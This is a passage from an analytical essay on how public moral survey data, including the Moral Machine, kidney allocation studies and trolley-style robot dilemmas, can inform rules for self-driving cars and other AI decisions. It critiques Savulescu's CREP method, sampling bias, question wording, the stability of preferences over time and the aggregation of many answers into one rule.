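| Number of lives | Save more | Don't trade lives | Save more | Save more | Count it |
| Age | Save the young | Ignore it | Save the young | Probably save the young | Perhaps count large differences |
| Sex | Save women | Ignore it | Ignore it | Ignore it | Ignore it |
| Disability | Save the non-disabled | Ignore it | Depends on its effect on well-being | Perhaps count it if very severe | Needs more research |

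The conclusion about sex is surely correct, but the argument for it is weaker than it appears in the table. Savulescu and colleagues say that behind the veil we would want men and women to have an equal chance. But if a car must hit either a man or a woman, our chance of survival behind the veil is 1/2 whether the rule is to save the woman, save the man or toss a coin. Women also live several years longer than men on average, so a strict utilitarian has a small reason to save the woman. Savulescu and colleagues reply in effect that the two lives have broadly equal value. That is reasonable, but neither theory specifies how small a difference must be before we can ignore it. Of the three theories, only the Kantian view rules out choosing by sex without this extra assumption.

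The table leaves open a factual question about disability. Savulescu and colleagues cite evidence that people, including doctors, are poor at predicting how they would feel if they became disabled, and Oregon's respondents may have made the same mistake. Savulescu later argues that blind, deaf and paralysed people have a strong claim to equal consideration because they report being as happy as others after adapting. But he thinks nobody would reasonably give a permanently unconscious patient an equal claim to an organ.

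### The German commission's rule

Savulescu and colleagues take their example of a Kantian policy from Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose members included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and car company executives. For unavoidable accidents, the commission's ninth rule prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, and forbids people who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who are not involved.

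Under the same rule, however, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination. A vaccine harms a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and it is in everyone's interest to reduce the overall risk of infection. Programming that minimises the number of victims could likewise be acceptable if it lowers the risk to every road user equally. The commission still refuses to infer that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It says that saving as many people as possible might be reasonable if several are already in imminent danger, but its members could not reach a consensus.

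This position is much closer to public opinion than Taurek's. Savulescu and colleagues recognise that the commission doesn't recommend tossing a coin, but they don't mention that it allows for general programming, and they call the Kantian approach "wildly inconsistent" with the public's preference for saving more lives. The vaccination argument resembles their own contractualist one, since both are based on what would be in a person's interest before she knows whether she will be a victim. If they had used the commission's actual view, all three theories might have given at least some support to counting lives.

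The commission's condition is hard to meet, though. A rule of saving the larger group protects people who usually travel in groups better than it protects someone who always cycles alone. The rule might lower everyone's risk but not equally, so the cyclist could object that it fails the commission's test.

### The Intensive Care Lifeboat study

To show how few people accept Taurek's view, Savulescu and colleagues cite an online survey that included a version of his example. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, Arora, Savulescu and colleagues (2016) asked participants which of two newborn babies should get the only intensive-care bed, or whether to toss a coin. They also asked whether a lifeboat should go to a sinking vessel with one passenger or to another with five. Savulescu and colleagues report that 107 of 109 people chose to save the five and two chose the coin. The original paper gives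 88 of 90, but both figures round to 98%.

The answers about newborns were less one-sided. When one baby had a 51% chance of survival and the other 49%, 52.7% of participants chose the baby with the better chance. About three quarters did so when the chances were 20% and 10%. When one baby could expect to live 41 years and the other 40, two thirds preferred to toss a coin. Arora and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought a one-year difference unimportant or doubted that doctors could predict it.

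Savulescu and colleagues use the last result to refine the contractualist view of age. They suggest that a car might save a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. The study by Arora and colleagues gives this suggestion little support. It concerned newborns, partly to leave age aside, so participants compared how long two babies would live rather than how old two people were. They also answered this question without a veil of ignorance, which the study used for only two comparisons, one about chances of survival and one about disability.

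The argument is also partly circular if we use a survey to work out what contractualism recommends and then cite contractualism in support of public attitudes.

### Does the size of the Moral Machine make up for self-selection?

Before applying the theories, Savulescu and colleagues had to screen the Moral Machine's data. They acknowledge "serious concerns" about its volunteers but say the dataset's massive size helps alleviate these concerns. They conclude that we can be reasonably confident the nine preferences in the data are "genuine global preferences".

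A large sample alone can't justify this. Suppose half of a population would save the young, and these people are twice as likely as the others to visit the website. Two thirds of the site's users will then favour the young, whether it attracts three thousand people or three million. A larger sample reduces random error but not this bias.

Savulescu and colleagues argue more convincingly that a large sample includes many people from groups that are rare in it. About 490,000 users reported details such as their age, sex, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. This is good evidence that the results don't come from young men alone. But those 490,000 are only about a fifth of all users, and they volunteered twice, first to play and then to answer questions about themselves.

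How much self-selection matters depends on the strength of the preference. Users spared the young roughly three times in four. An evenly divided population would produce that result only if people who favour the young were about three times as likely to play as people who favour the old, which seems unlikely. Much milder self-selection could have produced the slight preference for pedestrians over passengers. So I would trust the direction of the strongest preferences, but not their exact strength or the direction of the weakest ones.

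### Who chooses the questions and the theories?

CREP tests the public's answers, but it can easily leave the survey's questions unexamined. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) goes deeper, arguing that the dilemmas treat the ethics of self-driving cars as a matter of deciding what an individual driver ought to do and then making that the rule for every car. The German commission wanted to avoid such dilemmas through cautious driving, better brakes and safer roads. Savulescu's later paper discusses a similar choice, the speed limit, which he gives as 90 km/h in Singapore and 130 km/h in France. A lower limit could save far more people than any rule about whom to hit, but the Moral Machine gave users no way to choose one.

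The choice of theories matters just as much. In the Moral Machine example, utilitarianism and contractualism agree about numbers and largely about age, so they outvote the Kantian view by two to one. But a contractualist who has an equal chance of being anyone, and wants the best result for herself on average, will usually choose whatever a utilitarian would. Savulescu and colleagues cite a psychological study in which people's choices behind the veil closely matched utilitarian ones. Because the two theories share an argument, counting both adds little.

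We can reverse the result on age by replacing one theory. Harris proposed that everyone has an equal claim to a "fair innings" of about 70 years, so the 20-year-old and the 60-year-old would have equal claims. If the deliberators considered utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and the fair innings view, they would find two theories against favouring the young and one in favour.

Philosophers disagree even about what contractualism implies. Suppose two babies need the same bed, and one has a 60% chance of survival with it and the other 20%. Singer and colleagues argue that a self-interested person behind the veil of ignorance would give the bed to the baby with better odds. Since she is equally likely to be either baby, her chance of survival is then 30%, compared with 20% if the hospital tosses a coin. Harris replies that people behind the veil would be averse to risk, and would care about their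 chance of avoiding death when the hospital allocates the bed. Someone who turns out to be the weaker baby has no chance of survival under Singer's rule and a 10% chance with the coin.

Arora and colleagues found that 89% of participants sided with Singer when they imagined that one of the babies would be their own child. This is useful evidence about what people would choose, but Harris could still say that they chose badly.

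### When the theories disagree

Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no "ready recipe" for handling a widespread attitude that some theories support and others reject. They say a policy based on it may be legitimate, but its moral justification is only "qualified". This is a serious gap, since regulators most need help when good arguments conflict. In the Moral Machine example, CREP gives fairly clear answers about numbers and sex but leaves age and disability for further deliberation.

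One suggestion is to give more weight to ethical theories that capture the public's views, but this can count the same survey twice. Suppose 80% of people favour the young, and the deliberators give utilitarianism extra weight because it agrees with that majority. The deliberators have then used the survey once as a record of public attitudes and again as a reason to prefer the theory that supports those attitudes.

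Their other suggestion is better. They argue that public attitudes should count for more where thoughtful people reasonably disagree than where ethicists have reached a consensus. If the arguments for and against an age rule are balanced, there is a good democratic case for following the public's view. But ethical theory is then used only to establish that the question is open, and the policy depends heavily on how well the regulator screened the answers.

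Savulescu has since developed the approach in two ways. He now describes a "collective reflective equilibrium" in which deliberators can revise either the theories or the intuitions, which brings it closer to Rawls. He concedes that it is "not exactly clear" how to decide which to revise. He also searches more widely for relevant arguments. If a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old would each live another 20 years, the public wants to save the younger one, but neither utilitarianism nor the fair innings view supports this preference. Savulescu suggests that the younger person deserves more because she has had less life. This may be right, but deliberators who can keep adding arguments until one matches the public's view will rarely have to reject that view.

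The second development is "algorithmic bioethics", in which ethicists arrange the relevant values in a decision tree. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Savulescu and Dominic Wilkinson drew one up for rationing ventilators. Their decision tree requires a hospital to consider first how much a ventilator would raise each patient's chance of survival and how long each patient would need it. If a hospital ventilates ten patients who would otherwise die, it can expect to save eight if each has an 80% chance of surviving with ventilation, but only two if each has a 20% chance. In six weeks, one ventilator can treat three patients who need it for two weeks each, or one patient who needs it the whole time. If there are still too few ventilators, the hospital can take further steps, such as holding a lottery or considering patients' age.

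A decision tree lets critics see which step they disagree with and propose a replacement. It can also include different values that haven't been reconciled. But the ventilator tree isn't a full application of CREP. Savulescu says he and Wilkinson did not try to bring theories and public values into coherence. They made the first step mandatory because saving more lives was the strongest relevant preference in the Moral Machine, and because they judged it the least controversial. A preference about strangers in front of a car may not carry over to patients in a hospital. Savulescu's surveys about ventilators and intensive-care beds are more relevant evidence, and they also found support for saving patients with better chances.

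Savulescu suggests that programmers could eventually build such trees into AI systems. They would then have to settle details that a doctor can leave to judgement, such as when the difference between two patients' chances is small enough to ignore. His tree for mandatory vaccination needs even more interpretation, because users must judge whether a public health problem is grave and whether coercion is proportionate. He applied it to COVID-19 and concluded that compulsion was justifiable only for people over 65, but someone with a stricter idea of proportionality could follow the same tree and reject compulsion at any age.

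### Do experts filter out the public?

Experts using CREP can discard a public attitude either when they screen it or later, when they test it against ethical theories. Savulescu and colleagues think a fairly small group will inevitably shape policy on complex technologies. They want that group to include lay people and those the policy affects most, and to look for coherence among the public's intuitions rather than its members' own.

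Screening out biased attitudes is difficult even for a conscientious deliberator, because people easily mistake an attitude they disagree with for a bias. Savulescu and colleagues' discussion of disability illustrates this. Someone who believes that a disability is a mere difference will regard the public's preference for saving non-disabled people as prejudice and may screen it out before any theory is applied, while someone who believes that some disabilities make life worse will let it through. Deliberators therefore have to answer part of the moral question before they begin the procedure for answering it.

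Evidence suggests that experts and the public start from different views. Pierson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 824 US bioethicists. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, bioethicists are more likely than the public to think abortion ethically permissible and less likely to support paying organ donors. Gregg (2024) reports in *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion* that bioethicists generally favour preventing deaths regardless of age, while the public would give younger patients priority for ventilators and vaccines. This difference bears directly on CREP, because a panel of typical US bioethicists would begin its work sceptical of sparing the young, one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data.

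The size of these gaps is uncertain. *At the Table or On the Menu*, a response from the Christian medical association CMDA, says that differences in method prevent a direct comparison of views on paying organ donors. The survey also reached only part of the profession. Bernard Lo, in a comment published alongside Gregg's, notes that 1,749 people met its criteria, whereas US hospitals have about 27,000 clinical ethics consultants. Lo thinks the survey probably missed many who work for religious institutions, and so underestimated strong opposition to abortion.

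In an article by Kusterbeck, Pierson criticises the lack of diversity in bioethics, saying that a homogeneous field does not have the range of experience it needs for complex questions, and that this "undermines the legitimacy of a field that aims to shape practices". Gregg, by contrast, thinks that bending to public opinion to win trust makes for "poor bioethics". He argues that bioethicists have relevant training, rely on evidence, practise weighing competing values, and can be more objective than the public. He would welcome agreement with the public only after people had learned the facts and discussed the arguments.

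Gregg is right that a gap in opinion is not a fault in itself. If bioethicists have studied a question and most other people haven't, we should expect them to disagree sometimes. But the disagreement doesn't show who is right in a given case, and Gregg's claim about objectivity needs more support than he gives it, particularly if wording sways philosophers too. Part of Pierson's worry is also separate from this, because a panel could disagree with the public for excellent reasons and still overlook a problem that none of its members had faced.

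Saunders (2026), in *How Bioethicists Can Contribute to Democratic Deliberation*, argues that a democracy may give bioethicists special but limited influence, especially to raise objections on behalf of people who can't vote, such as children and future generations. Judges already restrain majorities in a similar way. He acknowledges that bioethicists are unrepresentative, but argues that this matters less if their main job is to object, because somebody else can still point out a problem they miss. A government could also choose a panel with extra members from groups that are rare among bioethicists.

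This defence covers only part of what CREP asks experts to do. Saunders would allow bioethicists to draft a policy for others to ratify, and CREP ends with a policy that the democratic process can reject. But experts also screen attitudes at the second step, and unlike raising an objection, wrongly discarding an attitude may keep legislators from learning that many people held it. The panel could reduce this risk by publishing every attitude it discarded, with its reasons, so that people who hold them can reply.

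Researchers have also started to survey experts alongside the public. Grimwade and colleagues used CREP to study human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers with a disease. According to *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)*, they ran one online survey for experts on such trials and another for UK citizens. The paper's version of CREP gives extra weight to intuitions that experts and the public share. Agreement may well be reassuring, since the two groups have different knowledge and interests. But if experts on these trials also join the panel that screens the answers, their opinions count at both stages, and a view that only the public holds is at a disadvantage.

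## When are people's answers reliable enough to use?

An attitude has to be reliable to pass CREP's screening step. To test this, a researcher has to check whether people's answers change when she offers another option, repeats the question or describes the case differently, and whether their answers fit what they do. Savulescu and colleagues think the Moral Machine did well on one such check, because users who read descriptions of the accidents answered like those who saw only pictures. But both groups had to choose between two outcomes, so the check can't show how much their answers depended on having only two options.

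### The missing third option

The Moral Machine gave users no way to say that a car should ignore a victim's sex. Bigman and Gray (2020) offered this kind of option in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population, about how to program a self-driving car that has to kill somebody. Some participants, chosen at random, had only two options, such as killing elderly people to save children or killing children to save elderly people. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

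With only two options, participants' answers closely matched the Moral Machine's, and 87.7% would save women rather than men. When a third option allowed equal treatment of men and women, 97.9% chose it. Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so we can combine these figures. Only about 2.1% of people reject equal treatment when it is offered, so at least 85.6% would save women if forced to choose but would rather the car ignored sex. A forced choice can therefore produce a large majority from a very weak preference, because it records which option people favour but not how strongly.

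Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made users choose between black and white people. The results might have revealed a racial bias, but this wouldn't mean that people want to share the road with racist cars. In one of Bigman and Gray's own surveys, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. The first car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people in danger, while the second's also depended on people's age, sex and status. The first car won 89.9% of the votes.

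The Moral Machine's researchers replied in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) that the word "kill" appeared in two of the options but not in the one about equal treatment, which made that option sound kinder than it was. That option could just as accurately have been worded as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. In a survey of 843 Americans, they reworded the option to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted it to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), though 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. But Awad and colleagues noticed that support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than before on half the questions. The wording affected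 people's answers, even if it didn't account for all of the support for equal treatment.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from a page where Moral Machine users could edit a summary of their decisions, using a slider for each of the nine factors. Putting a slider in the middle meant treating both sides equally. Among 585,531 users, the preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and law-abiding pedestrians remained strong. The most common position for sex and fitness was the middle. The results from the sliders and the dilemmas clearly differed only on status. Users had favoured high-status people in the dilemmas but mostly chose equality on the slider. Awad and colleagues accept that the dilemmas may have picked up a bias that users would be unhappy to see a car act on.

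The website started each slider at its estimate of the user's preference from the dilemmas, rather than at neutral. Some users may have left a slider near that point because they had no better idea. This makes the results for age less convincing, but the result for status more so, since users had to move away from the estimate to produce it.

Equal treatment also doesn't settle what a car should do. Suppose it is heading for a woman and can only avoid her by hitting a man. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a car that ignores sex could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two from one accident to the next. Staying on course is impartial, but it gives the woman no chance of survival, so someone who wants both people to have an equal chance would reject it.

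Paulo and colleagues gave 102 people each of these rules as a third option. Participants chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating. The table, which compares these results with those of Bigman and Gray, shows a larger difference between age and sex.

| Wording of the third option | Chose it for young and old | Chose it for men and women |
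|---|---|---|
| Treat their lives equally | 77.3% | 97.9% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 61.1% | 92.6% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (average) | 41.2% | 89.5% |

The samples differ, so we shouldn't read too much into the difference between any two adjacent rows of the table. But support for ignoring sex is overwhelming in every row, while support for ignoring age falls by almost half as the option becomes more explicit about who might die. A regulator who cited the 87.7% as public support for saving women would be badly mistaken. The forced choice exaggerates the preference for the young but doesn't fully explain it.

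None of this shows that a car should ignore sex. Some respondents may have chosen equal treatment because it sounds respectable, and Bigman and Gray note that people who discriminate often endorse equality. If so, the surveys overstate how many people sincerely hold that view. But a preference people would be embarrassed to defend is a poor basis for a public rule, because someone will have to defend the rule to a victim's family.

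### Asking the same question again

In most surveys, researchers ask each question once and assume people would give the same answer next week. This assumption matters for AI because researchers have proposed using models of people's moral preferences to help allocate scarce kidneys, including by breaking ties between patients. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested the assumption by repeatedly asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney.

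In each session, participants judged 60 pairs of invented patients. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the patients and of their characteristics shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. Sessions were about two days apart. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. The table shows one of the hardest repeated pairs.

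| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years on the waiting list | 9 | 7 |
| Weekly hours of work after the transplant | 40 | 30 |
| Past serious crimes | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | Normal | Underweight |
| Child dependants | 2 | 4 |
| Years of life gained | 10 | 15 |
| Alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 2% | 1% |

Waiting time, work, crimes and weight favour Patient A, and everything else favours Patient B. Keswani and colleagues measured how consistently each participant answered such a pair:

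Response stability = times she gave her most frequent answer / times she saw the pair

A participant who attends all five sessions sees the pair ten times. If she chooses Patient A eight times and Patient B twice, her response stability is 0.8 and her instability is 20%. Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20% across the six pairs and was higher for pairs with more trade-offs.

These percentages understate how inconsistent the answers are. Someone who tossed a coin every time would still usually get one answer more often than the other, and over ten repetitions her stability would average about 0.62. Pure chance therefore produces only about 38% instability, and 20% is more than half of that. If we pick two of the ten answers at random from the participant who chose Patient A eight times, there is a 36% chance that they contradict each other.

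Several of the same researchers had found similar instability in a smaller study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). They ran two experiments with up to ten sessions each, and analysed the answers of 19 people in one and 52 in the other. Individuals changed their answers 1% of the time or less on pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, and between 10% and 15% of the time on pairs that divided the participants. Only five of the 52 people in the larger experiment were perfectly consistent.

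Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people answer the same question differently. In the larger experiment, a window showed participants which patient was about to get the kidney and let them go back, but they went back less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs. On the pairs that divided people, participants also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, presumably because they were hesitating.

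Both studies found that people were least consistent when they seemed to think the two patients had similar claims. The researchers estimated this with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to infer priorities from choices between pairs:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = Σ β × (value for A − value for B), summed over the patients' characteristics

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of choosing each patient, and β is the weight the person gives to a characteristic. If the sum is 2, she chooses Patient A about 88% of the time, and if it is 0, half the time. So even a person whose weights never change will give different answers to a close case on different days.

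People may give different answers when a close case is repeated even if their values are stable. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that some participants were indifferent between the patients. The kidney studies, like the Moral Machine, gave them no way to say so, and a survey that presents each case only once will record a preference for whichever patient they happened to choose.

### How instability affects a model's predictions

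Repeated pairs reveal changes in particular answers. To look for changes in how a person decides, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers from each session. They had the models from two sessions predict the person's choices for 10,000 random pairs and compared the predictions:

Model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

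If a participant's Monday and Wednesday models agree on 80% of the pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, her model stability is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less often (a rank correlation of −0.12).

Two models of the same person can differ even if the person has not changed, because each is fitted to only 60 answers. Boerstler and colleagues checked this with a simulated participant who always followed the same rule: give the kidney to whoever has waited longest, break ties by the number of elderly dependants, and so on. In the larger experiment, models of the simulated participant from different sessions predicted the same choice for about 89% of pairs. The figure was about 80% for models of the same real participant and about 73% for models of two different participants.

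More than half of the apparent change in a real participant could therefore come from fitting the models. The remaining nine-point gap is better evidence that people decided differently on different days. A person's models agree with each other only six or seven points more often than with a stranger's, which seems remarkably little, but the comparison is a little unfair because the researchers used all of a person's sessions to compare her with other people and only one session at a time to compare her with herself.

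People who change their answers are also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on both kinds of stability. On both measures, 147 people were in the more stable half and 153 were in the less stable half. They then trained several models to predict answers they had held back. Neural networks each trained on one participant's answers were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the less stable group. A language model trained on everyone's answers was wrong five points more often for that group, though it did worse than the individual models for everybody. Predictions for the less stable group also tended to get worse the further ahead the model had to predict.

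A higher error rate doesn't always mean that a model describes someone's view less accurately. For the participant who chose Patient A eight times out of ten, a model that always predicts Patient A will be wrong 20% of the time, and no model that uses only the patients' characteristics can do better. If her two choices of Patient B were lapses, this model still describes her view accurately.

### Learning or noise?

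Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow "legitimate" changes in people's moral views and ignore changes that come from tiredness or distraction. Response stability can't distinguish between these kinds of change. One participant might choose Patient B in her first four answers and Patient A in the next six, while another goes back and forth but also chooses B four times and A six times. Both have a response stability of 0.6, but only the participant who switched once seems to have changed her mind.

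The order of a person's answers is therefore useful evidence, and so are her answers about other pairs of patients. If she has decided that drinking shouldn't count against a patient, it should stop affecting her choices whenever the patients drank different amounts.

But a lasting change can have a bad cause. The participants with the most stable responses relied on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues give two explanations. These participants may have grown tired and considered only what mattered most to them, in which case a developer might prefer their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what they thought by making choices, in which case the later answers are better. The data fit both explanations, but a researcher could test for fatigue by giving participants a month's rest, since those who were merely tired should go back to considering more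 characteristics.

Even then, we would not know whether the change was an improvement. Suppose a participant stops counting patients' past crimes against them. She may have concluded that hospitals shouldn't punish people, which is a good reason, or she may have got bored of reading that line. To find out, we need to learn her reasons, for example through an interview, and then judge whether they are good. A developer who always uses the latest answers assumes that every change is an improvement. Averaging all the answers instead gives views that participants have abandoned as much weight as the ones they now hold.

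Screening out everyone whose answers are unstable would also be a mistake. Keswani and colleagues found that people who took more characteristics into account were less consistent. A person who always gives the kidney to whoever has fewer convictions will be stable, because her rule is easy to follow. Someone who weighs eight considerations will sometimes waver, and may have thought about the question more carefully. A panel of only stable respondents would favour people with simple rules, including people whose rule is a prejudice.

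Both studies asked lay people about imaginary patients over about two weeks. Doctors might be more consistent, and anyone's views could change more over several years. Still, the results are a good reason not to let a single round of answers decide close cases, where a hospital would most want guidance.

### Judging the robot or its programmers

People's answers can also depend on whose action they are asked to judge. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave 1,002 US adults a story about a runaway train with four miners on board. If the train stays on its track, it will hit a wall and kill all four. Diverting it onto a side rail will kill one miner standing there. Each participant read one of four versions and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen.

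| Whose action participants judged | Should divert the train | Permissible to divert it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 73.1% | 71.1% |
| A repair robot | 78.7% | 71.1% |
| A repair robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| The engineers, who program the robot to divert the train or not | 65.3% | 62.9% |

People judged the repairman and the robot similarly, and chance could easily explain the 5.6-point gap between them. But 78.7% said the robot should divert the train, while only 65.3% said the engineers should program it to. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, or the 10.4-point drop when the story merely mentioned that engineers had programmed the robot. The evidence that people judge engineers more strictly than the repairman is weaker, because the 7.8-point gap falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

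Chen and Xie conclude that people apply stricter moral rules once they can see the human decisions behind a machine. That is a reasonable reading, but the effect is moderate, and most people in every group still favoured diverting the train. People gave nearly the same answers about the programmed robot as about its engineers, so reminding them of the programmers seems to have mattered more than which of the two they judged.

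Chen and Xie offer two possible explanations. People may accept a sacrifice in an emergency but dislike making it a rule for every future case. Or they may object to giving a machine such a decision at all. When participants explained their answers, 12.4% of those who judged the programmed robot raised this objection, compared with 5.6% of those who judged the engineers, which suggests that the objection doesn't fully explain the finding. Chen and Xie treat these figures as tentative, partly because they used a language model to sort the participants' explanations.

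A developer might use people's views on what a human should do, what a machine should do, or what the machine's designers should do. Views on what designers should do are the most suitable, because they address the developer's own decision. She chooses a rule months or years before a robot faces the dilemma, with time to think, and the rule applies to every robot she sells. Asking only about the robot also leaves out the fact that it has designers, and people need the relevant facts to make a considered judgement.

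This is a reason to ask people about designers, but it doesn't show that their stricter answers are correct. Each choice has the same consequences for the miners, whoever makes it. The German commission's comparison with vaccination even suggests that a general rule can be easier to justify than a sacrifice on the spot. A miner who is as likely as any of his colleagues to be on the train has good reason to want the robot programmed to save the four. If respondents overlooked this, a developer could explain it and ask them again.

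Anyone using the survey should also find out why people say no. Suppose it asks whether a robot should divert a train, killing one miner to save four. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save four wants the robot to leave the train alone. Someone who thinks robots shouldn't make such decisions may want a human to decide, and won't be satisfied with a robot that lets four people die. A yes-or-no question counts both as opposed to diverting the train.

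It also matters whether a survey asks what should be done or what is permissible. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said that the train should go onto the side rail but that sending it there was impermissible. Some may have misread the question. But Chen and Xie point out that in a tragic case, a duty to save lives might override the rule against killing without cancelling it, so that even the best choice wrongs somebody. A developer who asked only one of the questions would miss this conflict between people's answers.

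Chen and Xie didn't tell participants how the engineers had programmed the robot. People may be more forgiving when a system has learned its behaviour from data than when somebody wrote an explicit rule to kill one person and save four. Developers of systems that learn from data would need to ask people about those systems separately.

### What people say and what they do

Savulescu and colleagues want to correct survey answers that conflict with people's behaviour. In their main example, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so.

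Estimates of how many women actually end a pregnancy after a prenatal diagnosis of Down syndrome vary considerably. *Termination rates after prenatal diagnosis of Down syndrome, spina bifida, anencephaly* (1999), a review of studies from several countries, put the rate at 92%, according to Discover's *Down syndrome and abortion rates*. *Prenatal diagnosis of Down syndrome* (2012), a review of American research, found an average of 67% in studies of whole populations and 85% in hospital-based studies, with signs that the rate had fallen in recent years.

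The two percentages also describe different groups of women. *Has noninvasive prenatal testing impacted termination of pregnancy and live birth rates* points out that the older rates cover only women with a confirmed diagnosis, and some women decline the confirming test. Suppose that 100 women learn from a first screening that their baby probably has Down syndrome. Of these, 45 say they would end the pregnancy if it does, and 55 say they would not. All 45 take the confirming test, but only five of the 55 do, because the result would make no difference to most of them. If every test confirms the condition and every woman does what she said, 45 of the 50 women with a diagnosis end the pregnancy. That rate is 90%, even though only 45 of the original 100 women said they would end the pregnancy. If 22 of the 55 had taken the test, the rate would have been 67%.

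Women surely sometimes choose differently from how they expected, but we can't measure how often by comparing a survey of all pregnant women with the behaviour of those who sought a diagnosis. A researcher would have to ask the same women before and after the diagnosis.

If there is a real gap between people's survey answers and their actual decisions, it is still unclear which should count. A woman with a diagnosis has probably learned more about the condition than she knew when she answered a survey. But she may also be frightened, short of time or under pressure from her family, and Rawls wanted considered judgements to be free of such influences. Her decision also isn't necessarily a moral judgement about anyone else, since she can end her own pregnancy and think that another woman would be equally right to continue hers.

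Correcting answers to match behaviour can therefore make them worse. Imagine a manager who says employers should ignore race but tends to hire people of his own race. His hiring record is the better guide to whom he will hire next, but we should use what he says if we want his view of how a hiring program ought to work. Correcting his answer to match his record would put his bias into the program.

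Behaviour is more useful as a check on whether people mean what they say. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), participants drove a virtual car towards groups of pedestrians and couldn't avoid every group. They mostly spared the larger group, as most people in surveys say a car should. This makes it more likely that the survey answers are sincere, though choosing which virtual pedestrians to hit is very different from killing someone.

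### Approving of one car and buying another

The best-known gap of this kind for self-driving cars is between two survey answers, one about what is moral and the other about what people expect to do. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which Savulescu and colleagues cite against letting buyers program their own cars, found that people approved of cars that save the most lives but preferred to buy ones that protect their passengers. No one in the study actually bought a car, so it didn't compare what people say with what they do.

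In one of the study's six surveys, Bonnefon and colleagues gave 267 people 100 points to divide between ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points both when participants judged how moral it was and when they considered which cars other people should have. It got only 33 when they considered which to buy themselves.

People can judge a car the "most moral" and still be reluctant to buy it without contradicting themselves. They may be acting out of self-interest, like someone who believes everyone should pay a tax but hopes to avoid it. In that case, their reluctance gives us no reason to doubt their moral judgement. But a parent might also think she is entitled to put her child's life first, as many moral theories would permit. Her reluctance would then express a moral view that the question about the "most moral" car didn't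 capture. A researcher could test which explanation is right by asking whether it is wrong to buy a car that protects its passengers.

Bonnefon and colleagues are more cautious than Savulescu and colleagues about having governments set a common rule, because their own participants disliked that idea too. When 393 people rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy a self-driving car, the median was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimise casualties. If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, a rule that deters buyers could cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose the rule would save ten pedestrians a year but keep enough people in ordinary cars to cause fifty extra deaths. A regulator who wants to save as many lives as possible should then reject it, even though she agrees with the majority about what a car should do.

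She can use the purchase answers as a forecast and check them against sales. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that their survey results reflected public feeling about a very new issue and might not last.

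## What is lost when many people's answers are combined into one?

Even sincere and stable answers conflict, and a car that is about to hit somebody can only do one thing. A developer who wants the car to act on survey answers therefore needs an aggregation rule, which turns many people's answers into one decision. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues proposed a rule for the Moral Machine's data that averages everyone's moral priorities. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), Feffer, Heidari and Lipton showed that averaging can give a minority less than its proportional share of influence.

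### How the voting-based system works

Noothigattu and colleagues started with 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 Moral Machine users, about 14 each. They described each outcome with 23 numbers, which record how many characters it affects, in total and of each type, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

They then used a model much like the Bradley-Terry model in the kidney studies to estimate how much weight each user gave to each number. A user's weight vector is the list of her weights.

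Next, the researchers averaged the 1.3 million weight vectors. They did this in advance because a car in an emergency has no time to run a million models. In a dilemma, the car scores each outcome with the average weights and chooses the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues intend this only for dilemmas that the car has no technical way to avoid and that the law doesn't settle.

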